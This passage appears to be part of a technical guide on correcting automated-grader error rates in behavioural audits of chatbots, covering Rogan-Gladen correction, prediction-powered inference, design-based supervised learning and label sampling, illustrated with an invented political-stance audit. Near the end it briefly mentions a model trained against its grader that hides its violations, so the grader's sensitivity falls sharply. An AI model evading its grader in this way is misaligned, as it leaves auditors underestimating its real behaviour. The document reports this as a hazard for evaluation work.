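An auditor can have the grader score every reply and still report an accurate rate by using human labels on a random sample to correct the grader's rate. In the invented audit, the grader scores all 10,000 replies, and two annotators label 300 random replies from each half and settle their disagreements as described earlier. The grader flags 19.8% of the right-leaning half. In a typical sample of 300, it flags about 59 replies, but the annotators find only 30 that state a view. The grader's rate is therefore about 9.8 points too high, and subtracting this error gives 10%. The same correction lowers the left-leaning half's rate from 10.8% to 10%, which removes the false gap between the halves.

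Correction fixes the totals but doesn't change the individual labels. Of the 990 right-half replies that the grader flagged, 540 don't state a view, and they remain flagged after correction. A corrected total also doesn't show that the grader can replace a person. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that this is a separate decision, which correction methods don't address.

The labelled replies have to be a random sample of the ones being counted. If the annotators skip long replies, and the grader makes most of its mistakes on long replies, the correction will be too small.

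The larger assumption is that the human labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats human evaluation as the ground truth. If both annotators mistake 30% of the left-wing views for common sense, as in the earlier example, the correction will lower even a perfect grader's figure of 10% to about 7%, and more labels would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

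### Working back from the error rates

The oldest correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the relationship given earlier, r = sp + f(1 − p), where r is the reported rate, p the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

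The corrected rate is (0.108 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 10% for the left-leaning half and (0.198 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12) = 10% for the right-leaning half.

An auditor might instead pool the 600 labels and estimate a single false positive rate of 7%. The formula then gives (0.108 − 0.07)/0.83 = 4.6% for the left and (0.198 − 0.07)/0.83 = 15.4% for the right, which widens the false gap from 9 percentage points to 10.8.

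Correcting both halves with the same s and f always widens the gap, because it divides the reported gap by (s − f), which is less than 1 for any imperfect grader. This is right when the two halves have equal error rates, because equal errors shrink a true gap. If the gap came from unequal error rates, the division makes the false gap larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure with real models. Two graders marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. This exam has an answer key, so each model's true accuracy was known. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, and a minus sign means Qwen appeared to be ahead.

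| Subject and grader | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

Every uncorrected and shared-rate result in the table was in the wrong direction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. In biology, Mistral Large's s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Dividing 12.7 by 0.38 gives the 33 points.

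Fiedler recommends estimating s − f for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly did. In mathematics the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still doubled or nearly doubled one false gap and increased the other by half. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that pooling is safe. In the invented audit, 300 labels per half would give values of about 0.88 and 0.78, each uncertain enough that an auditor could easily miss the difference. It is safer to estimate separate error rates for every group that the audit compares, whatever the result of the check.

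A negative result is another warning that the error rates may be wrong. An auditor who applied the right half's error rates to the left half would get (0.108 − 0.12)/0.78, or −1.5%. Software usually reports this as zero, which hides the warning.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The formula gives exactly 10% only because the example uses the true error rates. With 300 labels from the right-leaning half, about 270 will be replies without a view, and the estimated false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 16%. An estimate of 8% would correct the reported 19.8% to about 14%, while an estimate of 16% would correct it to about 5%.

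Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

[ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where N is the number of replies the grader scored, n₀ the number of labelled replies without a view, and n₁ the number with one. For the right half, N is 5,000, n₀ is 270 and n₁ is 30. The standard error is 2.5 points, and 84% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false positive rate. An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would report a standard error of 0.7 points, and an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

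Dividing by (s − f)² also makes all three terms larger when the grader is poor. If s − f is 0.2, any error in the numerator becomes five times larger.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of true cases and other replies to shorten the interval. Their rule is an approximation for accurate graders that uses the reported rate in place of the true rate. For the right half, it would give about 55 replies with a view and 245 without. This mix is very slightly worse than the 30 and 270 in a random sample, because the reported rate is twice the true rate. The rule should do better where the reported rate is closer to the true rate.

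A corrected estimate can also be less precise than one from the human labels alone. With 300 labels and no grader, the standard error for either half is √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.7 points, compared with the 2.5 just calculated. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of graded items. For a grader that is equally accurate on cases and non-cases, their condition requires an accuracy of about 93% when the true rate is 10%, and about 85% when it is 50%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1 mini met it.

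### Prediction-powered inference

The subtraction at the start of this section doesn't require the error rates. It is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. The method makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. They demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

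Let G be the share of all replies that the grader flags, g the share of the labelled replies that it flags, and H the share of the labelled replies that people label yes. The plain estimate is

G − (g − H).

The tuned version adds a number λ (lambda) that controls how far the estimate relies on the grader:

H + λ(G − g).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that a suitable λ keeps its variance no higher than that of the estimate from human labels alone.

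Suppose the random sample from the right half contains too many flagged replies, 23% instead of 19.8%, and people find views in 12% of the sample. It probably contains too many views as well, so the estimate should come down from 12%. The plain version subtracts the full 3.2 points and gives 8.8%. But a flagged reply in this half has only a 45% chance of stating a view, compared with 1% for an unflagged one, so 3.2 points of extra flags should mean only about 1.4 points of extra views. The tuned version sets λ to the difference between those two chances, 0.44, and gives 10.6%.

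A noisy grader can make the plain version worse than ignoring the grader. The plain version treats every extra flag as an extra view, so it adjusts by the full amount. If the best λ is below 0.5, this overshoots by more than making no adjustment undershoots. On the left half, where false flags are rare, the best λ is 0.82 and the plain version works well.

The table gives standard errors in percentage points, with 5,000 scored replies and 300 labels per half.

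| Method | Left-leaning half | Right-leaning half |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The order of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no labels and large samples, the plain version is never less precise than Rogan-Gladen, and no standard method using the same information is more precise than the tuned version. The guarantee requires that the labelled items are chosen at random and that λ isn't overfitted to them. With a few dozen labels, an auditor can estimate λ on some of them and apply it to the rest.

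Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each set had 414 to 494 comparisons, and they kept the human votes for a random 10% of them. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 0.76 wide covers most of the possible range, so an auditor gets almost no information from it.

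The graders seem to have added nothing even to the tuned result, since a textbook interval from those 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. They judged these comparisons poorly, with s − f between 0.14 and 0.46. Correction kept their bias out of the result but couldn't add information that their verdicts lacked.

Fiedler's results give the tuned version qualified support. In mathematics, with separate labels for each model, its two estimates put Gemma 0.9 and 0.8 points behind Qwen, and both intervals included the true lead of 0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points when the true figure was 4.8. The first interval missed that figure, and the second only just included it. An unlucky set of labels may partly explain these errors, since the method is unbiased over repeated random samples. For a grader this weak, Fiedler advises making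 a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

The invented audit needs to estimate the gap between the halves. With 300 labels per half, the 95% margin on that gap is 4.8 points from human labels alone and 3.4 points with the tuned correction. Either margin is small enough to show that the reported nine-point gap is mostly or wholly false, but too large to rule out a true gap of two or three points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,700 labels per half from human labels alone and about 1,000 with the tuned correction, a difference that would save the two annotators nearly 50 hours of combined work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning such studies.

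These margins are calculated as if replies were independent. But the two halves cover the same topics, and the chatbot may behave similarly on all prompts about the same topic. The auditor can account for this with a bootstrap, resampling whole topics and repeating the entire calculation each time, including the estimates of λ or the error rates.

### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists met this problem before auditors did, because they often use models to label thousands of documents and then analyse the labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from the later analysis contained the true value only 40% of the time.

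Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives every document a corrected label:

corrected label = m + (R/π)(Y − m).

Here m is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label, and R is 1 if people labelled the document and 0 if they didn't. π is the probability of choosing the document for labelling. The auditor sets π, so nobody has to estimate it.

If m is the grader's verdict and people label 300 of 5,000 replies, π is 0.06 and 1/π is about 16.7. An unlabelled reply keeps the grader's verdict. A labelled reply that the grader wrongly flagged gets 1 + 16.7 × (0 − 1), or −15.7, because it stands in for about 16 other false flags that nobody checked. That value makes no sense as a label for a single reply, but the average over all replies is right. In the right half, the grader flagged 990 replies. Subtracting 16.7 for each of the roughly 32 false flags in the sample and adding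 16.7 for each of the three missed views gives about 500 replies, or 10%.

With that choice of m, the method is the same as the plain prediction-powered estimate. Any gain over it comes from a better m. To get one, Egami and colleagues train a second, statistical model on the human labels to predict the label a person would give, using the grader's verdict and any other recorded information about the document. They split the labels into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others, so that no label is used to predict itself. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

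In the invented audit, the type of task could be very informative. Suppose that all the grader's false flags in the right half are on requested essays, as in the earlier explanation of its errors, and that the chatbot never adds its own view to an essay. A model given the verdict and the task would learn to ignore flags on essays. The standard error for the right half would fall from 1.4 points to about 0.7, without more human labels. Real errors won't divide so neatly by task, but recording each prompt's task, topic and length is easy.

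An auditor can also use the corrected labels in a regression to test whether opinions depend on the prompt's side after allowing for topic and task. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using GPT-3 to label which were about the economy. When half the bills were about the economy, the method's typical error was 14% lower than that of human labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3 had five examples to follow.

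The correction saved less labelling when used to estimate simple rates. Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels and the open model Flan-UL2 to estimate how common various categories were in sets of about 500 texts. For misinformation, the model was 78% accurate and its raw rate was off by 9 percentage points on average. The correction removed that bias and reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3, about the same gain as adding 35 human labels. For toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate and its raw rate was off by 35 points, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9. Flan-UL2 is an old model, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current graders. The correction should still make any grader safe to use, but it will save much labelling only if the grader is good.

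The tests described here used exam answers, political texts, social-science datasets and votes on chatbots, not replies from a behavioural audit. No one has yet measured how much human work these methods save when the behaviour is deception or a political stance.

### Choosing which replies people label

In a purely random sample, most of the labels go to easy cases. Of 300 random replies from the right half, the grader would leave about 241 unflagged, and people would find views in only three of those. The auditor can do better by sampling flagged replies more heavily, then weighting each label by the number of replies it represents.

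| Right-leaning half | Grader says yes | Grader says no |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 990 | 4,010 |
| Replies that people label | 150 | 150 |
| Weight of each label | 6.6 | 26.7 |
| Views people find, on average | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Views this implies in the half | 450 | 50 |

The weighted total is 500 replies that state a view, or 10%. The standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for a random sample of the same size. Without the weights, the auditor would report that 70 of 300 replies, or 23%, state a view. That is further from the true rate than the grader's figure.

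In the second column, there is about a 15% chance that the 150 unflagged replies contain no views. The estimate would then be 9% on average, and the usual formula would give far too narrow an interval, because it would treat the number of views the grader missed as known to be zero. An auditor who is mainly worried about missed views should give more of the labels to unflagged replies.

Every reply must have some chance of selection for human labelling. Labelling only the flagged replies would identify the false flags but not the views the automated scorer missed. Weighting cannot correct this, because a reply with no chance of selection would need an infinite weight.

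With a scored scale, the auditor can sample more heavily near the cut-off. With two graders, the auditor can sample more of the replies on which they disagree, as long as people also read some on which they agree, to find errors that both graders make. If people label one in five of the disputed replies and one in 50 of the rest, a single missed view among the undisputed replies counts as 50, or one percentage point of a 5,000-reply half. Such uneven weights can make the estimate noisier than one from a simple random sample. Sampling the replies of greater interest at two or three times the rate of the rest is a reasonable start unless a pilot supports a higher ratio.

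Some methods of selecting items for human labelling don't suit this purpose. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and has people label the one on which the grader's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them across all the items. This reduced the average error in estimating grader-human agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection. But the method gives up unbiasedness, and the selected items no longer have simple, known sampling probabilities. An auditor who needs both an agreement figure and a corrected rate should sample items for labelling with known probabilities, and can then estimate agreement from the same labels with the same weights.

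### Keeping the correction up to date

A correction applies only to one combination of grader, rubric, audited model and prompts. The record should therefore include the grader's exact version, its full prompt with the rubric and anchor examples, its temperature and reasoning settings, and the dates of the run. It should also include the grader's raw output, so that others can check how the software turned it into labels.

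Fiedler points out that if only the grader or its prompt changes, the auditor can run the new version on the replies that people have already labelled, without any new human work. But if the auditor wrote the new prompt by studying the grader's mistakes on those labels, the grader will do better on those replies than on the others, and the correction will be too small. The auditor should therefore use separate sets of labels to improve the grader and to correct its scores.

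A company can also change a grader model without changing its name. To catch this, the auditor can rerun the grader on a fixed set of labelled replies before each audit and count the verdicts that differ from last time. If two runs used to differ on 1% of replies and the new run differs from the last one on 4%, the old error rates no longer apply.

When the rubric changes, the old human labels may be wrong under the new version. If the change is narrow, such as a rule about opinionated essay titles, people need to relabel only the replies to which the rule could apply. If the change is broader, such as a new definition of what counts as a view, they need to label a new sample.

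Reusing old human labels is most tempting when the audited model has a new version. The best argument for it comes from Lee and colleagues, who show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the behaviour becomes more or less common, provided that the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, while prediction-powered estimates become biased. If next year's chatbot stated a view in only 2% of its replies to right-leaning prompts, the grader would flag 13.6% of all replies to those prompts. Rogan-Gladen with last year's error rates would correctly give 2%. The plain prediction-powered estimate, using last year's labels, would be 3.8%. The tuned one would be 7.2% because it starts from last year's human rate of 10%.

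The grader's error rates may not carry over to a new model, which may write longer replies, hedge more or make its remaining violations harder to see. In the earlier example of a model trained against its grader, sensitivity fell from 80% to 29%. Applying the old sensitivity to the grader's new rate of 0.8% would give an estimate of 1.0%, when the true rate was 2.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as length and style could break their assumption, and in Fiedler's biology results, error rates differ widely between two models on the same questions. A newly audited model therefore needs its own human labels. A small new sample can show whether the old error rates are badly wrong, but with 30 true cases it won't detect a modest change.

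Publishing the labelled replies and the grader's verdicts lets other people recompute the corrected rates, try a different grader or dispute the labels of contested sentences such as "abortion is healthcare". A useful file has one row per labelled reply, with the prompt, the reply, both annotators' original labels, the settled label, the grader's verdict and the reply's probability of selection. It also needs the grader's verdicts on the unlabelled replies, because the correction uses those too.

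If the replies are published, a developer could train a model or a grader on them, and either would then look better on those replies than on other replies. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by releasing the labels after the audit and drawing new prompts and a new labelled sample for the next one, but this requires more human labelling each time.
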